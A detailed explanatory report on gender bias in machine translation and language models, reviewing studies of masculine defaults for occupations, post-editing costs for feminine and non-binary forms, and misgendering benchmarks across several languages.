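The percentages follow from the scores against an even split and exclude the translations that showed no gender, on average less than 15%. They are easier to interpret than the employment scores, which look milder for Greek than for French even though Google Translate wrote masculine forms more often in Greek. The published scores imply that men do about 51% of the work in the French reference figures and 57% in the Greek ones. A system that wrote only masculine forms would score nearly 1 in French but only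 about 0.75 in Greek, so Google's 0.72 is almost the highest possible Greek score.

On average, the systems gave 374 of the 436 occupations the same gender in more than 80% of the texts, and 293 of them the same gender in every text. Only about 30 occupations had anything like a mixture of genders. The stories and news reports about a given job differed a lot, but this hardly affected the gender the systems chose.

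We would expect this rigidity from systems that pick the likeliest form, but it doesn't explain why the form is so often wrong. Over 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries in France were women in 2023, yet most of the systems wrote them as men in over 80% of the French texts. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues suggest that the output resembles the labour market of several decades ago. Women dominated secretarial work then too, so the masculine default is a better explanation in this case than old data.

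They also sorted occupations by stereotype, using 1975 American ratings. In French, Google Translate used masculine forms about 98% of the time for stereotypically masculine jobs, 97.5% for neutral jobs and 54.5% for feminine ones. For Claude, the figures were 97.5%, 93% and 38.5%. Both systems used masculine forms for neutral jobs, such as visual artist or secondary-school teacher, almost as often as for masculine ones, and much less often only for jobs strongly associated with women. As in Hungarian, the choices matched stereotypes slightly better than they matched employment figures.

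### From Basque into Spanish and French

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, published in March 2026, covers newer models. Its researchers adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences, correcting any that were ungrammatical, illogical or unnatural. They ran these through 15 systems and compared the results with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service.

For each system, the researchers calculated the correlation between the share of feminine forms it used for a job and the share of women in that job. A correlation of 1 would mean the two shares rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

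| System | Correlation, into Spanish | Correlation, into French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters) | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.066 | 0.158 |

A system that always chooses an occupation's majority gender can't be expected to reach a perfect correlation with women's actual share. If occupations were spread evenly from 0 to 100% women, its correlation would be about 0.87. GPT-5's correlation in Spanish is much lower, at 0.487, which means that differences in women's actual share account for about a quarter of the variation in its output.

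Newer and more general models were not reliably better. NLLB, a translation model from 2022, did far better than Claude Sonnet 4. Training on the source language seems to help, since a version of the larger Llama 3.1 model with extra training in Basque had a correlation of 0.409 when translating into Spanish, compared with 0.215 without that training. The researchers ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its figures may understate its ability.

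Correlation also doesn't measure how often a system uses feminine forms overall. A system could use them for 20% of nurses, 10% of teachers and no engineers, and score well despite using masculine forms for nearly everyone. All 15 systems favored masculine forms in Spanish, as did the 14 that could translate into French.

The same researchers also tested translation into Basque, where a system rarely has to choose a gender. They prepared masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and compared translation quality. Most of the differences were small and not statistically significant. Only Batua, a Basque translation service, translated masculine Spanish sentences significantly better than feminine ones on both quality measures. The large skew seems to appear when the target language requires a choice of gender.

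### The housekeeper's score of 23.4

In the most striking of the Basque results, the systems used masculine forms for housekeepers about 85% of the time, on average, when translating into Spanish, although women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country. The 85% is calculated from the average masculine GRAPE score of 23.4, which means that the systems used masculine forms 24.4 times as often as men's 3.5% share of the occupation would predict.

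Measured against an even split, the same translations score only (85 − 50) / 50, or about 0.7, because the formula now divides by 50 instead of 3.5. The table shows the same calculation for the five mostly female jobs with the highest scores.

| Job | Women in the job | GRAPE against employment | Masculine forms this implies | GRAPE against an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% | 0.7 |
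| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% | 0.9 |
| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | about 100% | 1.0 |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% | 0.9 |

The housekeeper has by far the highest score against employment, but of these five jobs it is the one that the systems made feminine most often. Sorting by the employment score mostly sorts the jobs by how few men do them. (The cashier's 6.9 is slightly above 6.6, the highest score that the formula allows for a job with 13.2% men, so one of the published figures must be a little off.)

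The formula can also make a bias look small. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine, and its feminine score in Spanish was 0.18, far below 23.4. Because the job was 85% female, a system that used feminine forms every time would score only 0.18, so a low score can mean that the translations leave out men entirely. Farkas and Németh's B has a similar weakness. A single "he" for the Basque housekeeper would give a B of about 27.

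The housekeeper result is still harmful. Systems that write masculine forms 85% of the time for a job that is 96.5% female have reversed the actual split, and the 85% figure describes this much better than "23.4" does. The result also contrasts with ChatGPT's Italian translation of a male housekeeper as the feminine "la governante". The stereotype attached to a job in one language pair is evidently a poor guide to how systems will translate it in another.

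### Have language models improved on older systems?

Tests published in 2026 suggest that translations only partly copy the gender split of occupations. *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs* (Xu and Mendes, 2026) compared two translation services with two language models on 120 WinoMT sentences. Each sentence mentions two people and has a pronoun for one of them. The results below are for the other person, whose gender the sentence leaves open.

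| System | Masculine forms for 60 typically male jobs | Feminine forms for 60 typically female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 60 | 46 |
| DeepL | 59 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46 | 41 |

In Xu and Mendes's study, Google Translate never translated a typically male job as feminine, while DeepSeek did so 14 times. The language models were less stereotyped, though all four systems followed the stereotype more closely for typically male jobs than for typically female ones. Xu and Mendes compared the translations with stereotypes rather than employment figures, so their results can't show how far any system exaggerates the real split.

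For the person with a pronoun, the order was reversed. Google Translate gave the noun the right gender 67.5% of the time, DeepL 58.3%, GPT-4o 55% and DeepSeek 51.7%. Xu and Mendes chose only sentences in which the pronoun goes against the stereotype, so these rates are lower than they would be in ordinary text.

Some of the errors may also be reasonable readings of an ambiguous pronoun, as in the WinoBias sentence about the supervisor and the accountant. DeepSeek kept the pronoun's gender in 116 of the 120 sentences, so many of its errors may have come from linking the pronoun to the other person.

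Manna and colleagues use the term "prior bias" for the gender a model defaults to when it has no clues about gender, which was mostly masculine in their Italian test. They also compared their three language models with older systems, in which one part of the network processes the source sentence and another generates the translation. The best of the language models, TowerInstruct, got both genders right in 36.7% of the paired sentences, while mBART, an older system, did so in 38.5%.

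The improvement within the language models came from training them to follow translation instructions. Earlier training on translation data had not changed Llama 2's bias, but the instruction training reduced it by about ten percentage points and raised accuracy for women from 22.6% to 52%. Accuracy for men fell from 78.4% to 72.9%, so part of the change was a general shift towards feminine forms. This suggests that developers can change the default gender without collecting new translations, at least in small models like these.

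One possible remedy is to let a system choose among translations at random, according to their probabilities. This works only if the system gives the less common gender a reasonable probability. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, sampled 128 translations of the sentence "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair". The OPUS-MT models made the mechanic masculine every time in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. However, the sampling method discarded any word with a probability below 20%, so it could have excluded feminine forms even if the models gave them a probability matching the small share of mechanics who are women.

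In the same experiment, Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a technique that removes gender associations from the model's internal representation of job titles. The mechanic stayed masculine in Spanish, French and Russian, but the technique overcorrected in Ukrainian, where all the translations became feminine. Counting feminine forms would make this look like progress, although the model had only switched from all-masculine to all-feminine translations. Tower+, the newest model they tested, did better. In every language they tried, its translations varied more when the gender was unclear than when it was clear.

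The newest models in these translation tests, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out in 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) tested eight language models, including the later GPT-5.1, by asking them about 22 tasks, many of them household ones, and having them write stories about people doing those tasks. For tasks such as cooking and playing with children, the direct answers matched a survey in which women do more of the work, but the stories tended to have male protagonists. The stories shifted towards men for 15 of the 22 tasks. Writing a story isn't translating, but a model can give the right split when asked and still not use it when writing, which is a reason to doubt that better factual knowledge will solve the problem.

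### If the masculine form doesn't mean a man

Much of this evidence counts masculine forms as male, and defenders of the generic masculine reasonably object that this may overstate the skew. A translator who writes "el recepcionista" may not mean that the receptionist is a man. Experiments on readers could test whether they understand the phrase to mean a man.

Icelandic most clearly supports the objection. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites a study of 394 Icelandic job titles, of which 381 are grammatically masculine, eight feminine and five neuter. About 97% of these titles would count as masculine even if the translation system had no bias towards men. The paper also criticises a test set that supplied a masculine and a feminine version of every translation, which meant inventing feminine words in Icelandic, including one for "writer".

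*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) examined how six language models answered general requests in French. About 28% of the answers contained generic masculines when the request had none, and about 79% did when the request had them. These were chatbot answers, not translations, but the same tendency probably affects translations into French.

The objection is weaker for sentences about one particular person, such as the Basque ones. It also doesn't fit how systems translate women's jobs. In an example from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, six people walk into a bar, and Google Translate's Greek version makes the doctor, CEO and plumber masculine but the nurse, secretary and cleaner feminine. A translator who used the masculine generically would have used it for all six. When the nurse is feminine, readers have much more reason to think the masculine doctor in the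 same sentence is a man.

The fairest test would have human translators translate the same ambiguous sentences and attribute only the difference between their output and the system's to the system, since humans would presumably also write many masculine nouns. Neither the Greek and French study nor the Basque one did this. For now, the Hungarian test is the most reliable evidence of exaggeration because its output was in English, where the objection about masculine nouns doesn't apply.

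## What it costs to correct a translation into the feminine

In the experiment in *What the Harm?* (Savoldi et al., 2024), people took on average about twice as long to correct Google Translate's output when it had to describe a woman as when it had to describe a man, a difference of about 19 seconds per sentence. This is still the best direct evidence that gender bias makes machine translation a worse service for women. The gap is well supported, but its size depends on how the researchers counted time.

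### How the experiment worked

Savoldi and colleagues asked 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students to correct Google Translate's translations (post-editing) of English sentences from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks. Each participant received about 15 sentences in which anyone of unstated gender had to be translated as a woman, and about 15 others in which they had to be translated as a man. Nobody saw the same sentence twice, so different people produced the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence. Because everyone worked in both genders, a slow or fussy editor affected both totals. The researchers varied which gender came first, in case participants sped up or got tired, and didn't tell them what the study was about.

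Participants corrected translations of six samples of 250 sentences. Four samples used ambiguous sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor". Professionals corrected the Italian, Spanish and German translations of these, and the students also corrected the Italian ones. The fifth sample, translated into Italian, came from TED talks in which speakers refer to themselves, as in "I immediately began to doubt myself". The sixth, also translated into Italian, used English sentences that stated the person's gender. Google translated one version about a woman ("She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore") and another about a man, and participants corrected each translation, keeping the person's gender.

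The researchers asked participants to do light post-editing, which means fixing only what is essential. Participants worked in Matecat, a translation program that records the time spent on each sentence. If someone left a sentence unchanged, the researchers counted its time as zero.

They measured the amount of editing with HTER, which counts the words an editor inserts, deletes, replaces or moves, and divides the total by the length of the corrected text. Turning "il professore è arrivato" (the professor has arrived) into "la professoressa è arrivata" changes three words out of four, for an HTER of 75. In a longer sentence, the same three changes would give a much lower score.

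### Twice the time, three times the edits

The times below are hours and minutes for all 250 sentences.

| Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Extra time | HTER, feminine | HTER, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the source | 2:58 | 2:11 | 36% | 8.17 | 5.16 |
| Italian, TED talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 76% | 8.07 | 3.16 |
| Italian, ambiguous | 2:38 | 0:57 | 178% | 16.51 | 5.47 |
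| Spanish, ambiguous | 2:13 | 1:13 | 81% | 14.88 | 5.76 |
| German, ambiguous | 2:12 | 0:30 | 334% | 15.62 | 2.54 |
| Italian, ambiguous (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 330% | 13.18 | 1.79 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 116% | 12.74 | 3.98 |

The feminine versions took longer and needed more edits in every sample, and all the differences were statistically significant.

Correcting the ambiguous Italian sentences into the feminine took students 98 minutes longer than correcting them into the masculine, and it took professionals 101 minutes longer. The percentage gaps differ much more, at 330% for students and 178% for professionals, which Savoldi and colleagues describe as a significant widening. The students' percentage is higher because they spent so little time on the masculine versions. They mostly changed only the gendered words, while the professionals also improved the style. The extra time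 was almost the same for German, at 102 minutes, and clearly lower only for Spanish, at about an hour.

According to the paper's summary, feminine translation takes "four times the editing operations", but the paper's average HTER is 12.74 for feminine and 3.98 for masculine, a ratio of about 3.2. The "four" may come from averaging the ratios of the six samples, which gives about 3.9, but the same method would make the time ratio 2.7 rather than two.

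Correcting translations into the feminine took longer almost entirely because more sentences needed correction. On average, participants changed 221 of the 250 sentences when writing the feminine and only 64 when writing the masculine. Each changed sentence took about 40 seconds in the feminine and 64 seconds in the masculine, and the feminine was faster per changed sentence in all six samples. A typical feminine correction is therefore quick, such as changing an article and a noun ending. The few masculine sentences that needed work probably had more complicated problems.

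The sample with the smallest gap is the most damaging for Google because the English pronouns specified gender, so ambiguity can't excuse the difference. Participants changed 142 sentences when the pronoun was "she", compared with 83 when it was "he", and the feminine corrections took 47 minutes longer.

### The buyer or the translator pays

Many people pay a translator to correct machine output. Savoldi and colleagues estimated what this would cost for 5,629 words, the average length of the three Italian samples that professionals corrected. They assumed a normal translation rate of €0.09 per word, and translators receive only part of that rate for post-editing.

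Some agencies set that part according to HTER. In the price list that Savoldi and colleagues used, a text with an HTER of up to 10 earns 35% of the full rate, and one between 10 and 20 earns 40%. The feminine versions had an average HTER of 10.92 and the masculine versions 4.60, so the prices are:

- Feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 40% = about €202.63
- Masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 35% = about €177.30

The customer pays about €25 (14%) more for the feminine text, but only because its score of 10.92 is just above the threshold. At 9.9, the two versions would have cost the same, even though the feminine one would still have needed twice as much editing. If the agency had priced the three samples separately, only the ambiguous Wikipedia sentences would have cost more in the feminine, because the feminine scores for the other two were just above 8.

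The result could also change with the editor. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with language-technology experts who corrected machine translations. The translators had an average HTER of 8.0, and the experts' average was more than 10 points higher. That gap is larger than the one between feminine and masculine in Savoldi and colleagues' experiment, and enough to move a text into a higher price band.

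Other agencies pay a flat rate per word. At 35% of the full rate, both versions cost €177.30, and the translator does the extra work without pay. In these three samples, the feminine versions took 78% longer to correct on average, so the translator would earn about €65 per recorded hour on them and €116 on the masculine ones.

Payment by HTER corrects only a small part of this. It raises the translator's earnings on the feminine text to about €75 per recorded hour, still far below €116. The translator therefore bears most of the cost under either scheme, though under HTER the customer pays a little of it. Savoldi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that underpaid translators might skip some corrections, which would leave the woman with a worse text.

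The extra time and expense are small for any one person. At the experiment's average rate, a ten-sentence biography would take about three more minutes to correct, and the price difference on 200 words would be about 90 cents. Both matter more to a translator who corrects such texts every day.

### Automatic scores and measured effort

Each test sentence in this experiment has two human reference translations, one feminine and one masculine, and software checks which one the machine output resembles more. A common score for this is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference.

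Savoldi and colleagues found that the difference between a sentence's feminine and masculine BLEU scores barely predicted the difference in editing. The correlation was −0.19 with HTER and −0.18 with time per word. Perfect agreement would be −1, because a high BLEU score is good and a high HTER is bad. BLEU therefore accounted for less than 4% of the variation in editing. In individual samples, the correlation with HTER ranged from −0.44 to 0.19, so in some it had the wrong sign. COMET, a newer score that uses a neural network, did worse overall, at −0.12. HTER and time had a correlation of 0.54 with each other.

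Savoldi and colleagues conclude that automatic scores may not reliably reflect the harm to users. This is clearly right for single sentences, but the scores seem more reliable across a whole sample. BLEU was about 5% lower for the feminine than for the masculine when the English stated the gender, 15% lower for the TED talks, 20% for Spanish, 23% for ambiguous Italian and 25% for German. These five samples fall in the same order when ranked by extra editing time. Five samples aren't many, but a developer could probably use BLEU to find which language has the worst problem. It would be a poor guide to how bad the problem is, since a 25% gap in BLEU corresponded to a 334% gap in editing time.

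### How the design affects the result

Several choices made the gap look larger than it would be in everyday use. Counting unedited sentences as taking zero time probably affected the percentages most. An editor has to read a sentence before deciding to leave it alone, and the masculine versions had far more unedited sentences (186 on average, against 29 in the feminine). If reading and approving each one took ten seconds, the average times would be about 2:32 for the feminine and 1:39 for the masculine, so the feminine would take about 50% longer instead of 116%. The German gap would fall from 334% to about 110%. Ten seconds is only a guess, but reading certainly takes some time, and the feminine versions would still take much longer to edit under any plausible estimate.

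Every sentence also mentioned at least one person whose gender the translation had to express. From the TED talks, the researchers kept only sentences in which Google's output contained one of the gendered words they were studying. This is reasonable for biographies, CVs and official letters, where such sentences are common, but a washing machine manual has hardly any. Savoldi and colleagues say that sparser text would only make the bias harder to detect, but it would also reduce the extra work of correcting it. If one sentence in ten refers to a person, the extra work per page falls to roughly a tenth.

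Participants also had to change more words than a real user might. In the ambiguous samples, they gave the assigned gender to everyone whose gender was unspecified, including people mentioned only in passing. One sentence mentions a doctor and "some of the patients", and participants correcting it into the feminine had to make the patients female as well as the doctor. A woman doctor correcting a text about herself would have no reason to change the patients.

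Because the gender was assigned, participants knew to look for gendered words and fixed errors that an ordinary editor might miss. The experiment therefore probably overstates how long people spend on these corrections in practice, and it doesn't measure the harm from errors that editors leave in the text.

*Sesgos invisibles* (Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano, 2025) reports on 29 translators and post-editors who, in 2022 and 2023, corrected Spanish translations of news items from the European Medicines Agency. The instructions asked for publishable quality and set no time limit. One text referred to Emer Cooke, the woman who runs the agency, and DeepL gave her the masculine titles "presidente" and "director ejecutivo". Three participants left her titles in the masculine. The paper gives this as 30%, which makes sense only if about ten of the 29 worked on DeepL's version of that text and the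 others worked on versions by human translators or post-editors.

None of the 29 changed "expertos" (experts), which Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano count as a failure because "especialistas" would have included women. This is a weaker example than the masculine titles for Cooke, since "expertos" is an ordinary generic masculine and the titles are mistakes. People who were supposed to produce a publishable text left those mistakes in. All three had little or no experience of post-editing. With so few people, the 30% is only weak evidence of how often this happens.

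Testing professional translators probably made the gap smaller, because they know the target language well and can correct an ending in seconds. Savoldi and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for people with weaker language skills, some of whom can't check the output at all. The students were only a partial test of this, because they were native Italian speakers with good English. They needed about as many extra minutes as the professionals.

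Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest thing to a replication is a check within the study. Some of the professionals were volunteers from the European Commission's translation service and others were paid, so the researchers had both groups correct the same 125 ambiguous Italian sentences. The volunteers took 1:13 for the feminine and 0:27 for the masculine, and the paid translators took 1:07 and 0:26. The result evidently doesn't depend on one group of translators, but both groups used the same translation system and had their time measured the same way.

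### Would a language model need less correction?

Savoldi and colleagues tested only Google Translate, leaving out chatbots such as ChatGPT because most people and companies still used standard translation systems at the time. That reason is weaker now, and the experiment's most important open question is probably whether a newer system would narrow the gap. No one appears to have timed people correcting a language model's output into each gender.

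Tests of the output suggest that a gap would remain. Ngo, Li and Sakaguchi, in *Towards Equitable Translation*, asked ten language models to translate sentences of the form "I am" plus a nationality into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Most could produce both genders but tended to write the masculine more often. The test closely resembles a woman translating a text about herself. *ConGA* (2026) found too many masculine forms and too few feminine ones in Italian translations by both the Tower language models and the older mBART.

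The gap in editing effort between women and men might be smaller with language models. In Manna and colleagues' Italian test, mBART gave the right gender for 83% of the men and 47% of the women, a difference of 36 to 37 percentage points. For TowerInstruct, the best of their language models, the difference was 21 points. If editing effort follows accuracy, a woman would still have more to correct than a man, but the difference would be smaller. Part of the narrowing comes from lower accuracy for men, not higher accuracy for women.

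A user can also tell a chatbot that the text is about a woman. For ambiguous sentences, this could remove most of the extra work by supplying the missing gender. Savoldi and colleagues considered such instructions unrealistic, since users would have to know about the bias before they thought to mention their gender. An instruction may also help less when the English already includes "she" and the system still uses the masculine. The 36% gap for those sentences could therefore be a better estimate of the remaining extra work than the 334% gap for German.

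Instructions have had mixed results so far. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested four language models from English into French on masculine, feminine and gender-inclusive translations. All four scored highest on the masculine, lower on the feminine and lowest on the inclusive forms. More informative prompts improved the inclusive translations for three of the models, but tended to make the masculine and feminine ones worse. Masculine translations still scored higher by a statistically significant margin.

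A second system could also do the correcting. Nunziatini and Diego (2024) had a language model revise machine translations into gender-inclusive Spanish in *Implementing Gender-Inclusivity in MT Output using Automatic Post-Editing with LLMs*. If this worked reliably, it would replace much of the editing that Savoldi and colleagues timed, but someone would still have to read the result.

### Correcting a translation for a non-binary person

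Savoldi and colleagues studied only masculine and feminine forms because they worried that unfamiliar non-binary forms would slow people down for reasons unrelated to the system's bias. Lardelli and Gromann (2023) show in *Gender-Fair Post-Editing* that this concern was sensible.

In one study, six professional translators corrected DeepL's German versions of three English texts, each about 150 words long, about non-binary actors in television series. They had to use a different kind of gender-fair language in each text. In one, they reworded sentences to avoid gender. In another, they used forms such as "Leser*in" (reader), which joins the masculine noun to the feminine ending with a star. In the third, they used a neosystem, a set of invented endings that adds another gender to German, as in "Lesernin".

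Rewording took about 20 minutes on average, the star forms 18 and the neosystems 24. The differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with six translators whose speeds varied so much. One needed about ten minutes for each text, while two others spent about 35 minutes on the neosystem. Everyone did the neosystem text last, so tiredness may have slowed them down, or practice may have sped them up.

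These times work out to between 7 and 9 seconds per word. In Savoldi and colleagues' experiment, correcting ambiguous sentences into the German feminine took slightly under 2 seconds per word. The comparison is rough because the texts and instructions were different, but those differences alone probably don't explain a fourfold gap. DeepL had made gender errors in 26 of the 31 relevant phrases, often by misgendering the actor or translating the singular "they" as a plural, and the translators had to invent a solution for many of them. A star doesn't work neatly for "doctor", because the feminine "Ärztin" changes the first letter of "Arzt", and the usual German word for a nanny, "Kindermädchen", contains the word for "girl".

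Editing time also measures only part of the burden. Most of the translators found neosystems the hardest approach, and one had "little attention left for the rest of the translation". About 35% of the analysed passages in that text contained at least one mistake in the new forms. So a non-binary person could pay for a correction that takes much longer and still receive a text with errors.

Lardelli and Gromann didn't compare biased output with unbiased output, so their figures can't show how much of this effort DeepL caused. A translator working without machine output would have struggled with "nanny" too. In Lardelli's later study, *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025), twelve language professionals either translated such texts from scratch or corrected machine output. Correcting the biased output was usually faster, but the participants generally found both tasks demanding. *Gender-fair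 language in translation and post-editing* (2025), a book on the same kind of experiment, also found that neosystems required more on-screen activity and mental effort, and that translators used them less successfully.

Correcting a few endings is usually much quicker than translating a biography from scratch, so a woman is still better off with machine translation, even if it saves her less time than it saves a man.

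## People who are misgendered and users who cannot check the output

Many people affected by gender errors in translation can't see the errors or have no agreed form to replace them with. Researchers know much less about what happens to them than about people who can see and fix the mistakes, such as a woman who corrects her own translated biography. The table grades the evidence for each group as "measured" (somebody counted the effect), "reported" (affected people described it) or "argued" (it rests on reasoning or on research about something other than translation).

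| Group | Do systems get the gender wrong? | Does this harm people? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | Measured | Reported by a few, otherwise argued |
| Trans men and women | Measured for men and women in general | Argued |
| Speakers of Bengali and similar languages | Measured | Argued |
| Men in jobs associated with women | Measured | Argued |
| Users who can't read one of the two languages | Measured for men and women in general | Measured for other translation errors, argued for gender |
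| People in asylum, medical or legal proceedings | Argued | Argued |

### Non-binary people

Some non-binary people use the singular "they" in English, and others use neopronouns (recently coined or revived pronouns such as "xe"). In *What about em?*, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) tested how three commercial systems translate these pronouns from English into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian, using 164 sentences and eight sets of pronouns. Gender-neutral pronouns often led to errors of grammar or meaning elsewhere in the sentence, so a non-binary person could get a worse translation overall as well as the wrong pronoun. When the systems translated one of the more traditional neopronouns, the result was gendered 56% of the time.

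Lauscher and colleagues also translated from Danish into English, and the neutral pronoun "hen" became "he" in about 72% of cases. This is harder to excuse than the results for translation from English. Italian and German have no standard neutral pronoun, so there is no obvious correct translation for "xe", but "hen" can be translated into English as "they".

When an English text calls a non-binary person "they", even a careful human translator might not know which German pronoun to use, because the English doesn't show which one that person uses. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, asked non-binary people which pronouns they use in other languages. For German, one answered "sie", which is also the ordinary word for "she", and another answered "nin".

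The lack of training text explains much of the failure. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021 and found over 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and about 4,500 of the neopronoun "xe", most of them references to an organisation called Xe. "Ze", another neopronoun, appeared about 7,400 times, but usually as a Polish word meaning "that". Neopronouns are presumably at least as rare in the paired sentences that translation systems learn from. "They" is common, but most of its uses are plural, so a system has to work out from context when it means one person.

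Dev and colleagues' survey is the main evidence that non-binary people themselves see translation as a high-risk use. The 19 respondents tried Google Translate and demonstrations of two other kinds of language software, one that finds the names of people and organisations in a text and one that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Eight respondents ranked translation first for the severity of its representational harm, six the pronoun software and four the name finder. For allocational harm, seven ranked translation first, six the name finder and four the pronoun software.

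These are margins of one or two people. All the respondents were familiar with AI, all but two were white, and most lived in the United States. Dev and colleagues ran the survey mainly to test whether their questions worked. The ratings are a little more informative than the rankings, since 11 of the 17 people who rated the representational harm from translation gave it 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 meant it "significantly hinders lives".

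Some respondents gave examples of actual translations. In one, a French sentence about two women's wedding began "Elle et sa femme" (she and her wife), but Google Translate's English version began "she and his wife". The French "sa" agrees with "femme", so it can mean "his" or "her", but the sentence mentions no man. Another respondent pointed out that "kathoey", an accepted word for trans people in Thailand, translates as "ladyboy", which the respondent would find extremely offensive in English.

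Evidence about the effect on people's wellbeing comes from outside translation. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), a study of how language models handle pronouns, cites research that found higher rates of anxiety, depression and other distress among trans and non-binary people who were repeatedly misgendered. A mistake by Google Translate might hurt less than one by a colleague, or it might hurt more if it appears in an official letter. Lauscher and colleagues surveyed affected speakers of several languages (their paper gives the number of respondents as both 44 and 49) to recommend how systems should treat pronouns, but opinions on that don't show how much distress current errors cause.

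The systems tested in *What about em?* are more than three years old. Newer language models may do better, particularly if a user tells them which pronouns to use. But *Do They Understand Them?* reports lower accuracy and "pronounced misgendering" for the rarer pronouns, and GPT-4 almost never chose a neutral pronoun in the *Translate With Care* test.

### When the source states the gender

Misgendering is easiest to measure when the source text makes a person's gender clear. Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google, built *MiTTenS*, a test set for this purpose that covers 26 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Lingala and Assamese. The part for translation into English has 1,744 passages, each about a single person of known gender, so a program can score the output by looking for "he" or "she". Translations out of English are much harder to score automatically,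 and the published results don't include them.

Many passages target known weaknesses. In the Spanish sentence "Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria" (she came right away when she found out because she is a good librarian), only the last few words show that the librarian is a woman, but the English translation has to start with "she". A system can read the whole Spanish sentence before translating it, but it has to use a clue from the end to choose the first word. Other passages are in languages such as Finnish, where the pronoun doesn't indicate gender but a word like "mother" or "aunt" does.

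Robinson and colleagues tested seven systems in December 2023, and the table below shows results for five of them. The last column gives each system's lowest score for any combination of language, gender and type of passage.

| System | Overall accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.1% | 66.7% |
| PaLM 2 (an earlier Google model) | 99.0% | 71.4% |
| NLLB, small version | 98.0% | 28.6% |
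| GPT-3.5 | 95.9% | 42.9% |
| Mistral 7B (small open model) | 92.7% | 14.3% |

Misgendering looks nearly solved by overall accuracy, since GPT-4 made a mistake in only about one passage in 110. The low scores in the last column are also less alarming than they look. The scores of 71.4%, 42.9%, 28.6% and 14.3% are all sevenths, so the groups behind them may have contained as few as seven passages, and a single error could move a score by 14 points. These scores are useful for showing developers where to look, but they are poor estimates of how often users meet an error.

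These scores are far higher than those in the Italian experiment by Manna and colleagues. The systems were stronger here, but the task was also easier. Each passage had only one gendered person, so the system couldn't attach a pronoun to the wrong person, and English mostly needs only a pronoun where Italian also needs nouns and adjectives to agree. The results suggest that good systems rarely misgender someone in a simple passage translated into English, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens when a text with several people is translated into Italian.

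Every system did worse when the correct pronoun was "she" than when it was "he", even though no passage was ambiguous. So the remaining errors affect women more, including trans women whose source text describes them correctly. Robinson and colleagues report no separate results for trans people. Even if trans women and other women are misgendered at the same rate, the error could harm a trans woman more, because it may disclose something she keeps private or repeat an insult she has often heard. The test measures errors rather than their consequences, so it can't show whether this happens. It also leaves out non-binary people, which Robinson and colleagues list as a limitation.

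### Bengali and other languages with little training data

Bengali has about 300 million native speakers and no separate words for "he" and "she". Researchers call it a low-resource language because there is relatively little digital text in it for training systems. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, had the free version of ChatGPT translate 50 Bengali sentences of the form "he/she/they is a [job]" into English, using common American occupations. Ghosh, a native speaker, entered each sentence on ten days. ChatGPT wrote "he" every time for 29 jobs, "she" every time for 11, and "he/she" every time for six, including lawyer. The pronouns for the other four jobs varied over the first three days before settling, and ChatGPT never used "they" for any job.

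Native speakers of five other languages prepared versions of the same sentences, which Ghosh and Caliskan ran once each.

| Source language | Jobs with "he" | Jobs with "she" | Jobs with "he/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Farsi | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

Ghosh and Caliskan also wrote Bengali prompts in which a person gets up, does something and goes to work. They combined eight activities with eight jobs. When the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT wrote "she" for every job, including the doctors and engineers who had been "he" in the short sentences. The translation might therefore get a woman doctor's gender right, but only because the prompt also mentions an activity such as cooking.

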